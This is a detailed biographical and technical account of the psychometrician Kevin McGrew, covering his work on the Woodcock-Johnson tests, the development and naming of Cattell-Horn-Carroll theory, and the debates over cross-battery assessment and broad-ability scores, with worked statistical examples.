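# Kevin S. McGrew: from school psychologist to co-author of the 2025 definition of AGI

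## Training, school practice and first work on the Woodcock-Johnson tests, 1974 to 1996

Kevin S. McGrew is an American educational psychologist who began as a school psychologist, giving intelligence tests to children, and went on to build such tests. McGrew did much of the statistical work behind the Woodcock-Johnson, a family of individually given tests of cognition and achievement, and helped define Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a widely used classification of human cognitive abilities. In October 2025 McGrew and 32 co-authors published "A Definition of AGI", which defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of the abilities such an adult has from CHC theory.

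### How an intelligence test produces a score

In an individually given intelligence test, an examiner gives one person a series of short tasks and records each answer. In a typical task, the examiner reads out some digits, such as 4, 9, 2, and the examinee repeats them backwards. The strings get longer until the examinee fails. For decades examiners used a printed easel and a paper record. With the newest edition of the Woodcock-Johnson, the WJ V, the examiner uses a laptop and the examinee uses an iPad (LaForte, Dailey and McGrew, *WJ V Technical Abstract*, 2025). The standard cognitive battery of the WJ V has 14 of these short tests.

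The number of right answers is the raw score, and on its own it means very little. Is 30 a good result? That depends on how other people of the same age do. So the developers first give the test to a large sample that resembles the population (5,837 people for the WJ V), and the score distributions of that sample are the norms. Suppose the nine-year-olds in the sample average 24 right answers, with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 6. Testers then convert a raw score to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

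standard score = 100 + 15 × (raw score − age mean) / age standard deviation

If nine-year-olds' results follow a bell curve with an average of 24 right answers and a standard deviation of 6, a nine-year-old with 30 right answers gets a score of 100 + 15 × (30 − 24)/6 = 115, which is higher than about 84% of children that age. If twelve-year-olds average 33 with the same standard deviation, a twelve-year-old with 30 right answers gets 92.5.

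People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and more so when the tests are alike. Factor analysis explains the correlations among many tests by a smaller number of underlying abilities, called factors. For example, suppose that tests of vocabulary and general information correlate at 0.64, that matrices (find the missing piece of a pattern) and number series also correlate at 0.64, and that every correlation across the two pairs is 0.32. Two factors reproduce these figures exactly if each test correlates at 0.8 with its own factor and the two factors correlate at 0.5 with each other. Two tests of the same factor should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and two tests of different factors at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.

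The two factors in this example are broad abilities. The first pair's factor is acquired knowledge (Gc), and the second pair's is fluid reasoning (Gf), the solving of unfamiliar problems. Because the two factors correlate, the analyst can repeat the procedure one level up and explain their correlation of 0.5 by a general factor, g, which is what scores on all cognitive tests have in common. Narrow abilities are one level below the broad ones. Given enough tests of fluid reasoning, those that require induction (finding a rule from examples) will tend to correlate slightly more with one another than with those that require deduction from stated rules, so induction counts as a narrow ability within fluid reasoning.

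In *Confirmatory factor analysis and multidimensional scaling for construct validation of cognitive abilities*, Tucker-Drob and Salthouse (2009) pooled data from 38 studies, covering 8,813 people aged 17 to 97 and 16 measures of five abilities. Alongside factor analysis, they used multidimensional scaling, which plots tests as points on a map, with highly correlated tests close together. Abilities shade into one another on such a map, whereas a factor model sorts tests into separate groups. The number of groups and the boundaries between them are partly a matter of judgment, and psychologists have argued about them for roughly a century.

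### From Moorhead to St. Cloud

McGrew earned a bachelor's degree in psychology at Moorhead State University, Minnesota, in 1974 and a master's in school psychology there in 1975. *K. McGrew CV* (2011) lists the later posts and their dates. McGrew worked as a school psychologist in Onawa, Iowa, from 1975 to 1977, then joined the public schools of St. Cloud, Minnesota, as a school psychologist and child study coordinator. McGrew took leave from 1985 to 1987 for research posts at the University of Minnesota, then returned to the St. Cloud schools for a quarter of each week and spent the rest on research and grant development for the district and the university. McGrew received a doctorate in educational psychology from the University of Minnesota in 1989, with a thesis on how to define adaptive and maladaptive behaviour. In 1990 McGrew became a professor at St. Cloud State University, mostly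 teaching educational psychology, with between a third and two-thirds of the time released for research at the University of Minnesota until 1996.

Biographies disagree about how long McGrew practised in schools because they count different periods. The Creativity Post's *Dr. Kevin McGrew* gives 10 years, which fits his full-time work from 1975 to 1985. Interactive Metronome's *Dr. Kevin McGrew Bio* (2010) gives 14 years, from 1975 to 1989, without deducting his two years of leave. Deducting them gives 12, the figure in APA Division 16's *Kevin McGrew, PhD* and in *Meet Dr. Kevin McGrew, PHD* on MindHub, McGrew's own site. None of the three figures adjusts for the final period, when he worked quarter-time. Counted in full-time years to 1990, the total is just under 11.

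*Educational Psychologist Kevin McGrew* (2012), an interview published by the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, includes McGrew's account of becoming interested in intelligence tests. Federal special education laws were new, and McGrew was testing hundreds of children a year and enjoyed "the art and science of a good assessment". McGrew then took to the way of interpreting the WISC-R described in *Intelligent Testing with the WISC-R* (1979), by the psychologist Alan Kaufman. The WISC-R, the Wechsler scale for children, was the main test in schools at that time. Later, a free copy of the Woodcock-Johnson, first published in 1977, arrived on McGrew's desk. McGrew persuaded the St. Cloud special education system to use it exclusively, set up a database of every score the schools produced, and began to learn psychometrics, the statistics of testing, without a teacher.

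McGrew also told Kaufman that two doctoral programmes had rejected him, probably in part because of his unremarkable entrance test scores. A third accepted him after he had written articles and a book. He gave this account some thirty years after the events, and the interview is imprecise about dates. For example, it describes him taking the WAIS-R as an undergraduate, although that edition of the Wechsler adult scale did not come out until 1981.

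### Working for Richard Woodcock

McGrew soon began publishing papers based on the database. The first, in 1983, compared the WISC-R with the cognitive part of the Woodcock-Johnson, and he had presented a version of it in Toronto the year before. Children referred for learning problems often scored lower on the Woodcock-Johnson, the newer test, by about 12 points on average in one sample of 30 elementary pupils. This mattered because schools commonly diagnosed a learning disability from a gap between a child's ability and achievement scores, so a lower ability score could shrink the gap and keep the child from getting special help. McGrew returned to this "discrepancy controversy" in a 1987 paper. His other papers from these years covered the norms for reading a child's profile of subtest scores, the verbal and nonverbal structure of the battery, and its factor structure.

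Richard Woodcock (1928–2024), the test's senior author, also wrote many other tests and had degrees in psychology, special education, and education and statistics from the University of Oregon, according to Special Education Today's *Richard W. Woodcock, 1928-2024*. McGrew says the two met by chance at a conference on learning disabilities in Minnesota, after McGrew had started publishing, and that "within a few years" McGrew was doing part-time data analysis for Woodcock. McGrew's CV suggests a shorter gap, since it dates the first journal article to 1983 and the first consulting, on Woodcock's language proficiency batteries, to October of that year. A week spent living and working with Woodcock on a special project began what McGrew calls an apprenticeship as a test developer. From then on, McGrew wrote about the Woodcock-Johnson in journals while also working for its developer. This is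 common in test publishing, but readers of the papers should know about it.

In his first book, *Clinical Interpretation of the Woodcock-Johnson Tests of Cognitive Ability* (1986), McGrew tried to teach school psychologists to apply Kaufman's approach to the new battery. According to the interview, he believes that the value of a test lies in showing a person's pattern of strengths and weaknesses, beyond the single IQ figure, and that tests are "dumb tools" whose worth depends on the clinician who uses them.

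Woodcock and Mary Bonner Johnson's revision of the tests, the WJ-R, appeared in 1989. McGrew was its main measurement consultant from 1986, while also working on the doctorate. McGrew calculated all the norms, did most of the statistical analysis and became first author of the 1991 technical manual. The revision team had met the psychologists John Horn and John Carroll in the mid-1980s, and the new battery followed Horn's theory of broad abilities.

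Every score depends on the norms, which the statistician calculates by estimating a mean and a spread for each test at each age. Any one age group in the sample is fairly small, so the raw averages vary erratically from one age to the next, and the statistician fits a smooth curve through them. In the example above, an error that set the nine-year-old mean two answers too low would add 5 points to every nine-year-old's standard score. According to Interactive Metronome, by 2010 McGrew had calculated or directly supervised national norms for more than 800 scores across the WJ-R and later batteries.

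McGrew promoted and studied the revised test in the early 1990s. In a 1991 talk, he called its cognitive battery "no longer the Rodney Dangerfield of intelligence tests", a reference to the comedian who complained of getting no respect. Between 1993 and 1995, he published papers relating its broad-ability scores to achievement in reading, writing and mathematics. A new version of the interpretation book came out in 1994.

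### Adaptive behaviour and personal competence

McGrew's doctoral research was on adaptive behaviour, the everyday skills of living independently, such as dressing, handling money and getting on with other people. IQ tests do not measure these skills, but a diagnosis of intellectual disability requires poor adaptive behaviour as well as a low IQ. McGrew's adviser at Minnesota, Robert Bruininks, put McGrew in charge of a series of studies on the subject, and the thesis grew out of them, as McGrew recalled on the ICDP blog (2016). The thesis tested a model by the psychologist Stephen Greenspan, who divided personal competence into physical competence, emotional competence, and practical, social and conceptual intelligence, of which IQ tests measure only the last.

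The clearest of these studies is a later one, *Confirmatory factor analytic investigation of Greenspan's model of personal competence* (McGrew, Bruininks and Johnson, 1996). It tested an altered version of Greenspan's model that the American Association on Mental Retardation had put in its classification manual. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers state in advance which measures belong to which factor, work out the correlations that would follow, and check how far these differ from the observed ones. The team tested three models this way, in separate samples of 180 students with mild disabilities and 143 with moderate to severe disabilities. The results supported Greenspan's original five domains and did not support the association's version, which had a separate construct of adaptive skills.

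A good fit shows only that a model did better than the alternatives the researchers tested, and every student in these samples had a disability. McGrew had also helped to test Greenspan's model on preschool screening data in 1992, when three of five candidate models fitted well, so a good fit does not single out one structure. McGrew believes the group was the first to publish empirical support for Greenspan's model, and wrote on the ICDP blog of still being puzzled that nobody else had continued the work after McGrew and Bruininks moved on to other things.

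### Students missing from the national data

Most of McGrew's released time in the early 1990s went to the National Center on Educational Outcomes, a federally funded centre at Minnesota for research on students with disabilities. Politicians were setting national education goals and wanted figures on progress towards them. In *An Investigation of the Exclusion of Students with Disabilities*, McGrew, Thurlow and Spiegel (1993) asked whether those figures covered students in special education. They listed 29 national data programmes, picked nine for their prominence or relevance, and searched their technical documents to find who decided which students to exclude, by what rules, and how many were excluded.

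Health and population surveys left out almost nobody, because a parent or other adult could answer for the person, but programmes that tested students directly left out between a third and a half of those with disabilities. In 1990 the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the country's main programme of school achievement testing, excluded 5.5% of its national sample, including students with limited English. McGrew and colleagues assumed that language accounted for a third of these exclusions, a proportion they borrowed from another survey. That left 3.7% of the sample excluded because of disability. About 9.3% of the student population had a disability and attended regular schools, so NAEP had excluded an estimated 40% of them (3.7 divided by 9.3). Had language accounted for half of the exclusions, the estimate would have been nearer 30%.

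The figures from NAEP's state-level tests are more reliable because they count students with an individualized education program, the written plan for a pupil in special education. Schools excluded 52.7% of these students on average. Under the same written rules, the rate was about 33% in Minnesota and 87% in the District of Columbia. None of these rates include the roughly 7% of students with disabilities who attended separate schools or learned at home, because the samples didn't cover them. Including them brought the overall estimate of exclusion to 40% to 50%.

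Many of the exclusions were unnecessary. In one federal survey of eighth-graders, researchers reclassified as eligible 58.5% of the students whom schools had excluded two years earlier. About 94% of those completed the survey, though this group again included some students with limited English.

Viadero (1992) reported the findings in the newspaper *Education Week* before the paper came out, in an article titled *Education Data Seen Bypassing Disabled Youths*. Spokesmen for several of the programmes conceded the weakness, although data from two of them showed only about 5% of the sample excluded. The figures are compatible because 5% of all students can be 40% of the students with disabilities. Thomas Hoffer, who represented one of the nine, a science and mathematics survey, answered that "any given study can't do everything".

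The centre's researchers wanted schools to include a student when in doubt, and surveys to collect at least partial information on everyone else. They also wanted common definitions of disability, because nobody could combine results from different surveys without them. In *The Identification of Individuals with Disabilities in National Databases*, McGrew, Algozzine and colleagues (1995) examined that problem in the databases of several federal departments. McGrew also advised a National Academy of Education panel on the exclusions in 1994 and 1995. In 1996 he took leave from St. Cloud State to work full-time for Woodcock on a third edition of the tests.

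## How Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory was assembled and named, 1985 to 2009

CHC theory joins two accounts of human ability that largely agree on what the broad abilities are but disagree about g, the general factor. The British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed g in 1904. Raymond Cattell, who had studied under Spearman, decided in the early 1940s that one general factor was not enough and split it into fluid reasoning (Gf) and acquired knowledge (Gc). One reason for separating them is that fluid reasoning declines from early adulthood, while vocabulary and general knowledge last well into old age.

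### Horn's list and Carroll's three levels

Cattell's student John Horn extended the list. By the late 1980s it also included visual processing (Gv), such as rotating a shape in the mind, and auditory processing (Ga), such as picking out the sounds in a spoken word. Horn also added short-term memory, long-term storage and retrieval, processing speed and quantitative knowledge. This extended Gf-Gc theory does not include g. In *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023) writes that Horn regarded g as a statistical abstraction that matched no real ability or mechanism in the brain. Cattell took an intermediate position, replacing g with several general capacities, including fluid reasoning, memory and speed, each of which limits performance on nearly every task.

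In 1981, a year before he retired, John Carroll, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, began to reanalyse other researchers' studies by one consistent method. The resulting book, *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), covers 461 data sets published between 1925 and 1987. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* lists 19 countries where the researchers tested people, counting England and Scotland separately. South Africa is the only African country on the list.

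Carroll arranged the results in three levels, or strata, with g at the top, eight broad abilities below it and the narrow abilities at the bottom. *Giftedness*, a 2026 review, puts the number of narrow abilities at over 70. The British psychologist Philip Vernon had drawn a similar three-level arrangement decades earlier, but nobody had based one on so much evidence. Horn compared the book to Mendeleev's periodic table. Carroll wrote in it that Gf-Gc theory "appears to offer the most well-founded and reasonable approach" to the structure of abilities.

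How could they agree on so much and still disagree about g? Take the four tests from the earlier example, where each test correlates at 0.8 with its own broad factor and the two factors correlate at 0.5. Horn would stop there. Carroll would put g above the two factors, then divide each test's loading (its correlation with a factor) between g and whatever the broad ability adds once g is out of the way:

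loading on g = 0.8 × √0.5 ≈ 0.566

loading on the rest of the broad ability = 0.8 × √(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.566

Two tests of the same ability should then correlate at 0.566² + 0.566² ≈ 0.64, and two tests of different abilities at 0.566² ≈ 0.32. Horn's version gives the same figures, so data this simple cannot distinguish between the two versions. With eight or nine broad abilities, a single g implies a particular pattern in the correlations among them, and the observed correlations may not fit it.

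McGrew later counted four basic differences between the two models, concerning g, mathematics, reading and writing, and memory. The table shows these differences alongside the classification in the third edition of the Woodcock-Johnson (WJ III), which McGrew helped to write.

| | Horn | Carroll | WJ III (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | None | g at the top | g at the top |
| Mathematics | A broad ability of its own | Quantitative reasoning is a narrow ability within fluid reasoning | Knowledge of mathematics is a broad ability; quantitative reasoning is within fluid reasoning |
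| Reading and writing | A broad ability of their own, in later versions | Narrow abilities within acquired knowledge | A broad ability of their own |
| Memory | Short-term memory is separate from long-term storage and retrieval | One broad ability for memory and learning, another for retrieval | As in Horn |

These classifications affect scores. If a number series test counts as fluid reasoning, a child who was taught mathematics poorly may appear to reason poorly. In 2003 Carroll and McGrew analysed 46 WJ III tests in a sample of 1,618 people aged 14 to 19, and McGrew completed the work in 2022. The two number tests that the WJ III manual had classified under fluid reasoning loaded on the mathematics factor instead.

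### From a meeting in Dallas to a combined framework

Some accounts date the first meeting of Carroll, Horn and Woodcock to 1985, but McGrew describes a documented meeting in Dallas in March 1986. It began regular consultation that lasted through two editions of the tests. The WJ-R, published in 1989, was the first individually administered cognitive battery organised according to Gf-Gc theory. McGrew worked with Carroll for about 17 years and with Horn for nearly 20, and considered both informal mentors.

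Woodcock then asked whether Horn's broad abilities would also appear in other publishers' tests. In a joint factor analysis, the same people take tests from more than one battery, so vocabulary tests from different publishers can load on the same factor. Woodcock used this method to analyse the WJ-R together with five other batteries, and suggested that psychologists "cross" batteries to measure every major broad ability. McGrew was doing similar work, and in March 1990 he gave a conference paper on the Gf-Gc factor structure of five batteries.

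McGrew made his main contribution to the theory in a 1997 book chapter. In *The continued evolution of the CHC theory of IQ* (2011), he recalls that the chapter proposed what he called a "synthesized Carroll and Horn-Cattell framework". Its broad abilities were close to Horn's, and the narrow abilities under them came mostly from Carroll. McGrew left g out because he thought it had little practical use in this kind of test interpretation, but he took no position on whether it exists.

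In the rest of the chapter, McGrew applied the framework to the major intelligence batteries, assigning their tests to broad and narrow abilities. A test's name is a poor guide to the ability it measures. Many psychologists, for example, took the Wechsler "performance" tests, such as copying a printed pattern with coloured blocks, as measures of fluid reasoning. McGrew and Dawn Flanagan, a school psychologist at St. John's University in New York, had asked in a 1996 newsletter article whether these tests measured fluid reasoning or visual processing. If they measured visual processing, a psychologist who had given the whole Wechsler battery knew much less about a child's reasoning than the score report suggested.

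### Cross-battery assessment

Once every test is classified, the gaps in a battery are easy to find. McGrew and Flanagan began developing cross-battery assessment, a method for filling those gaps, in 1995. They described it in a 1997 chapter and a 1998 handbook, *The Intelligence Test Desk Reference*, and applied it to the Wechsler scales in a 2000 book with Samuel Ortiz.

A psychologist might give the WISC-III, the Wechsler scale for children of that period, to a nine-year-old who reads badly and find that all the scores are ordinary. But the WISC-III has no test of auditory processing, which matters in learning to read because a beginner has to connect letters with the sounds in words. The examiner reads some questions aloud, but these measure memory or knowledge. The psychologist could therefore add two tests from the WJ III. In Sound Blending, the child hears the separate sounds of a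 word and says the whole word. In Auditory Attention, the child identifies spoken words against increasingly loud background noise. These tests had the highest loadings on the auditory factor in the analysis of 46 tests, at 0.58 and 0.41.

Say the child scores 80 on both. It is tempting to average them and report 80 for auditory processing, but this is wrong, because fewer children are that low on two tests than on one. If the two tests correlate at r, the combined score is:

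100 + 15 × (z₁ + z₂) / √(2 + 2r)

where each z is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, here −20/15 or about −1.33. With r = 0.4 the result is 76. McGrew later wrote a report on the general problem, which MindHub's *Special Reports and Publications* lists as "'Just say no' to averaging IQ subtest scores".

A child's WISC-III and WJ III scores are based on different norm samples from different decades, so some of the difference between the scores can come from the batteries themselves. No formula removes this problem, which McGrew had met in St. Cloud when comparing the WISC-R with the first Woodcock-Johnson.

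A more serious objection concerns using the method to diagnose learning disabilities. By 2015, 14 US states had adopted the pattern of strengths and weaknesses approach. Under this approach, a child has a specific learning disability if they have unexpectedly low achievement in some subject and a corresponding weakness in a particular cognitive ability. The child in the example, with weak auditory processing and weak reading, would be a candidate. John Kranzler, a professor of school psychology, described a test of the cross-battery version in the University of Florida's *Research Spotlight* (2017).

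Kranzler and colleagues used WJ III results from 300 people in three age groups, 6 to 8, 9 to 13 and 14 to 19. They tested how well weaknesses in broad abilities identified people with problems in basic reading, reading comprehension, calculation or mathematical reasoning, using the abilities that proponents consider relevant to each. The method was very good at ruling people out but poor at finding those with a problem. On average, it picked up 21% of true cases (sensitivity), and 34% of its positive results were correct (positive predictive value).

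If those averages held in a group with 100 true cases, the method would find 21 of them and miss 79. About 34% of the people it flagged would be true cases, so it would also wrongly flag about 41 others. Its good result on ruling people out means little by itself, because a method that never flagged anyone would do even better on that measure.

Flanagan and the psychologist Joel Schneider replied in a commentary that Kranzler's team had not tested the full diagnostic procedure. They argued that cross-battery assessment is a way of measuring abilities, and that the diagnostic procedure Flanagan had built on it requires further evidence about the child and a clinician's judgment. The study, they said, had replaced both with a statistical rule. If they are right, the 21% and 34% do not apply to the full procedure. But they did not show that the full procedure is accurate, and Kranzler's complaint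 was that states had adopted the approach before anyone had shown this.

McGrew had little to do with this argument. He says he contributed to cross-battery assessment in its formative stages, and he credits Flanagan and later colleagues with making it popular. The criticism does bear on his belief, held since the 1980s, that the pattern of a person's scores is more useful to a school than the total, because a pattern can describe a child correctly and still be a bad basis for a diagnosis.

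### The WJ III and the institute

McGrew's leave from St. Cloud State lasted four years, and he did not go back. The WJ III, by Woodcock, McGrew and Nancy Mather, came out in 2001. Its norm sample had 8,818 people, aged two to over 90.

In 1998, while on leave, McGrew founded and became director of the Institute for Applied Psychometrics, a private research organisation with an address in St. Joseph, Minnesota. Its stated purpose is to connect psychological and statistical theory with the practice of psychology and education. In September 2000 he became a visiting professor at the University of Minnesota, where he lectured, advised doctoral students in school psychology and consulted for the National Center on Educational Outcomes, which had employed him in the early 1990s. From spring 2005 he was also research director of the Woodcock-Muñoz Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports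 research and training in cognitive assessment. In 2008 he also became associate director of Measurement Learning Consultants, Woodcock's test development company.

During the years in which McGrew did most to promote CHC theory, he was an author of the leading test built on it, and two of the four posts on his 2011 CV were at organisations connected with Woodcock. Critics have also pointed out that the developers of the WJ-R and WJ III designed the tests to fit the theory, then used data from those tests to confirm it. McGrew broadly accepts this for the early years but calls it moot today, because other researchers have since found support for the theory in other batteries. He cites a 2020 study by Jacqueline Caemmerer and colleagues, which combined data from more than 3,900 people and six batteries and confirmed the CHC classification of 65 out of 66 tests.

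That answers the charge of relying on one publisher's data. It answers the charge of circularity less well, because by 2020 most major batteries had been following CHC theory for years. When developers choose tests to represent particular factors, analysts usually find them. Carroll's 461 data sets are better evidence on this point because they all predate the theory.

### Agreeing on a name

In the late 1990s Riverside Publishing was developing both the WJ III and the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet, another major intelligence test. Horn, Carroll, Woodcock and McGrew were all involved in this overlapping work. The name Cattell-Horn-Carroll came about because the people on the two projects needed a common term for the theory behind both tests.

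In 1999 Woodcock proposed a shared name to Horn and Carroll, and they discussed it in a series of conversations in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. According to McGrew's 2005 account, quoted in Knowledge's *John L. Horn*, they agreed verbally that "Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of cognitive abilities" made practical sense. McGrew compares the agreement to an arranged marriage. The names appear in the order in which the three men made their contributions. Cattell had died in 1998 and took no part in the decision. Nobody announced the agreement in a journal.

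The three names appeared together in print in Flanagan, McGrew and Ortiz's book of 2000, although its title still referred to Gf-Gc theory. McGrew and Woodcock (2001) then gave the first formal definition of CHC theory in the WJ III technical manual. School psychologists look things up in test manuals, which may be one reason the term spread so fast among them.

Carroll and Horn, the two living namesakes, both came to regret the name. In May 2003 McGrew spent a week working with Carroll, who was living with his daughter's family in Fairbanks, Alaska. Carroll was annoyed that "CHC theory" had caught on so quickly and that it implied a formal union of theories, which he had never agreed to. McGrew promised to help him correct this in a chapter they would revise together, but Carroll died on 1 July. McGrew learned only while researching the 2023 article that Horn had also expressed exasperation,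 within months of the agreement.

Later writers often credit McGrew with the whole merger. *Giftedness* attributes the 1997 synthesis to him alone, and *Validation of the Functional Cattell Horn Carroll (F-CHC) Theoretical Nomenclature*, a manuscript from the Woodcock Institute at Texas Woman's University, says the two theories were combined at McGrew's suggestion. In his own accounts, McGrew attributes the name to Woodcock. The broad abilities came from Cattell and Horn, Carroll supplied most of the narrow abilities and the evidence for three levels, and Woodcock had the idea of crossing batteries. McGrew combined the two lists of abilities into one, sorted existing tests into it and wrote the definition with Woodcock. He discovered no new ability, but he turned two long theoretical works into a classification that a school psychologist could use.

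In *CHC theory and the human cognitive abilities project*, an invited editorial in the journal *Intelligence*, McGrew (2009) urged researchers to adopt the CHC list as their common vocabulary. He called CHC a "broad umbrella term" for two models that differ in several ways, though he later conceded that he had not made this explicit enough. In November 2011 the editorial was sixth on the journal's list of most cited articles, and McGrew (2011) wrote in *Intelligent Insights on Intelligence Theories and Tests (aka IQ's Corner)* that this would make his "mom and dad proud". In a later count, it was the journal's most cited article for 2008 to 2015.

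McGrew had also searched publications for the words "CHC" and "Cattell-Horn-Carroll". He found that they began to appear in 2001 and 2002 and became steadily more common. He took this and a similar search of Google's book data as signs that CHC had become the consensus theory of intelligence. The counts show that psychologists had adopted the term, but they are weak evidence of consensus, since Horn and Carroll had both accepted it while disagreeing about g.

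The editorial also introduced a free online archive, a project of the Woodcock-Muñoz Foundation, with most of the data sets that Carroll had analysed. McGrew invited other researchers to retest the theory's structure with newer methods than Carroll had used.

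## Revising the theory, new test editions and court work, 2009 to 2026

The most important later change to CHC theory reversed a choice McGrew made in 1997. When he combined the two lists of abilities, he followed Horn and treated long-term storage and retrieval (Glr) as one broad ability, although Carroll had kept learning and retrieval separate. McGrew's later proposal to revise the model, listed on MindHub, is subtitled "Has Glr been incorrectly conceptualized since 1997?"

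### Learning and retrieval become separate abilities

McGrew made the revision with the psychologist Joel Schneider. In a 2012 handbook chapter they sorted the narrow abilities within Glr into two groups, and in the 2018 edition they made each group a broad ability. Learning efficiency (Gl) is how readily a person stores new information. In one test of this ability, a child learns a word for each of several unfamiliar symbols and then reads sentences written in those symbols. Retrieval fluency (Gr) is how quickly a person can bring known things to mind, for example when naming as many animals as possible in a minute.

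One practical reason for the split is that a combined score can hide a weakness. Suppose a child scores 80 for learning and 110 for retrieval. If the two tests correlate at 0.4, the combined score is 94, which looks ordinary, although the child may need far more repetition than classmates. The split had a precedent in Cattell's theory as well as Carroll's. McGrew traces the other 2018 proposals to hints in Carroll's book too. They include a broad ability for emotional intelligence and a distinction between navigating a large space and picturing small objects.

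The evidence for taking retrieval out of Glr is better than the evidence that retrieval is a separate ability. In the analysis of 46 WJ III tests that McGrew began with Carroll, two tests of learning new associations formed a factor, with loadings of 0.48 and 0.44. The two retrieval tests loaded on processing speed instead, at 0.25 and 0.43, and didn't form a factor of their own. "A Definition of AGI" (2025) nevertheless adopts the split and scores an AI system's memory storage and retrieval separately.

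### Networks without a general factor

McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023) applied a newer method, network analysis, to the WJ IV in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, and retrieval fluency did emerge as a separate group. In a factor model, fluid reasoning is a hidden cause that raises or lowers a person's results on every reasoning test. A network model has no hidden causes and represents each test as a point. The line between two points represents the tests' partial correlation, which is how closely their results are related after controlling for all the other tests.

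Among the four tests from the earlier examples, tests of the same ability correlated at 0.64 and tests of different abilities at 0.32. Holding the other two tests constant lowers these correlations to 0.59 and 0.08. Only the links within each pair remain strong, so the two abilities can be distinguished even though the model contains no factors.

The team analysed results on 20 tests from 3,258 people aged 9 to 19 in the WJ IV norm sample. Of the 190 possible links between pairs of tests, 149 were above zero, but most were tiny, and the team interpreted only the 26 that reached 0.15. The tests fell into seven groups that match CHC broad abilities: fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, visual processing, auditory processing, working memory, retrieval fluency and processing speed. Other researchers had analysed similar age groups from the same norm sample using models that included g, and had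 not found all seven.

This is good evidence that the groups are more than a product of one statistical method. It isn't evidence against g, and McGrew and colleagues accept that models with and without g can explain the data. They had chosen the 20 tests as the purest available measures of each ability. When they added the two WJ IV tests of learning efficiency, which they had left out because of earlier doubts, the groups became less distinct. The study therefore supports retrieval fluency as a broad ability, but learning efficiency, the other half of the split, still needs better tests.

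### How much a broad score adds

In 2019 the psychologists Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom raised a more practical objection. They argued that g accounts for most of the reliable variance in test scores, so a broad score adds little information beyond the total IQ. Canivez and other colleagues have urged psychologists to stop interpreting broad scores.

McGrew's own figures can be used to check this. His analysis of the 46 WJ III tests was a bifactor analysis, which separates g from the broad abilities as Carroll did. When a psychologist adds two tests together to make a broad score, the share of its variance that comes from g is:

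share from g = (g₁ + g₂)² / (2 + 2r)

where g₁ and g₂ are the tests' loadings on g, and r is the correlation between the tests that the model implies. Two tests of acquired knowledge have g loadings of 0.86 and 0.82, and r is 0.86, so the share is 1.68²/3.72, or 76%. The table gives the result for four pairs of tests.

| Broad score | Share from g | Share from the broad ability | Everything else |
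|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired knowledge (Verbal Comprehension, General Information) | 76% | 17% | 7% |
| Fluid reasoning (Concept Formation, Analysis–Synthesis) | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| Auditory processing (Sound Blending, Auditory Attention) | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| Processing speed (Visual Matching, Pair Cancellation) | 23% | 62% | 15% |

On these figures, Canivez and Youngstrom are right about knowledge and reasoning but wrong about processing speed, where most of the score is specific to that ability. A low fluid reasoning score mostly reflects low g, so a psychologist who treats it as a specific weakness will often be wrong.

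McGrew's main reply is that the bifactor method assumes its conclusion, because it lets g explain each test directly and leaves only the remainder to the broad abilities. In the article on Carroll's model at 30, he also borrows another psychologist's phrase, "psychometric iconoclasts", for researchers who run the same narrow analysis on every new test, and adds that creating something is harder than tearing it down. That may be true, but it doesn't address the statistical results. The same article includes the bifactor analysis behind the table. McGrew presents that analysis as support for Carroll's view that g is real and large, though he says his own views on g differ somewhat from Carroll's.

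His better evidence is that school subjects differ in their links to broad abilities, which a total IQ cannot show. In a network of broad abilities and achievement in 670 people, with an average age of 16, reading had direct links to five abilities, including auditory processing (0.14) and working memory (0.18). Mathematics had direct links to only three, which did not include those two. Fluid reasoning had a stronger link to mathematics (0.42) than to reading (0.22), but part of that difference comes from the choice of tests, since two of the three in the fluid reasoning composite involve number series or a miniature system of mathematical logic.

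Both findings can be true, because an ability can matter for reading across a large sample even when one child's score on it is too mixed up with g, or too imprecise, to act on. Choosing a teaching method requires evidence about individual children, and McGrew and colleagues concede that a proven link between CHC scores and interventions remains "elusive and controversial".

### Two new editions and a case for less testing

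McGrew co-authored the WJ IV (2014), which has separate batteries for cognition, oral language, achievement and early development. Based on the network study, he and his colleagues later warned that its auditory processing score mixes at least three broad abilities, partly because one of the tests involves listing words that begin with a given sound, which depends mostly on retrieval. They also advised caution with the fluid reasoning score for children who struggle with mathematics, since it includes number series, which had loaded on mathematics in the WJ III.

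McGrew is senior author of the WJ V, which Riverside Insights published in February 2025. The *Journal of Psychoeducational Assessment* published an independent review of its cognitive battery, and McGrew (2026) reproduced the abstract on IQ's Corner. The reviewers judged the evidence for reliability and validity robust overall but less convincing for children under six. The publisher collected the norms after the COVID-19 pandemic from a sample that also took the achievement tests. The reviewers thought some examiners might find the all-digital administration limiting. The developers added five tests and removed three, among them measures of auditory processing. A psychologist who suspects that poor auditory processing lies behind a child's reading problem may therefore have to look outside the cognitive battery, as users of the WISC-III did in the 1990s.

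Between these editions, McGrew argued that schools give too many intelligence tests. His 2022 article on the Cognitive-Affective-Motivation Model of Learning (CAMML) combines CHC abilities with personality, motivation and self-regulation. It builds on the work of the educational psychologist Richard Snow, who saw aptitude as a student's readiness to learn a particular subject, which depends on more than cognitive ability. Two students with the same reasoning score can differ in whether they commit to a task and keep at it, and an IQ test measures neither. McGrew wants psychologists to assess these things too and to choose cognitive tests selectively, instead of giving a complete battery to nearly every child referred for learning problems.

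School psychologists have largely ignored CAMML, a proposal that McGrew calls a "thought piece". His search in late 2025 or early 2026 found 28 citations, mostly from other fields. The argument is notable because McGrew made it while receiving royalties from an intelligence test.

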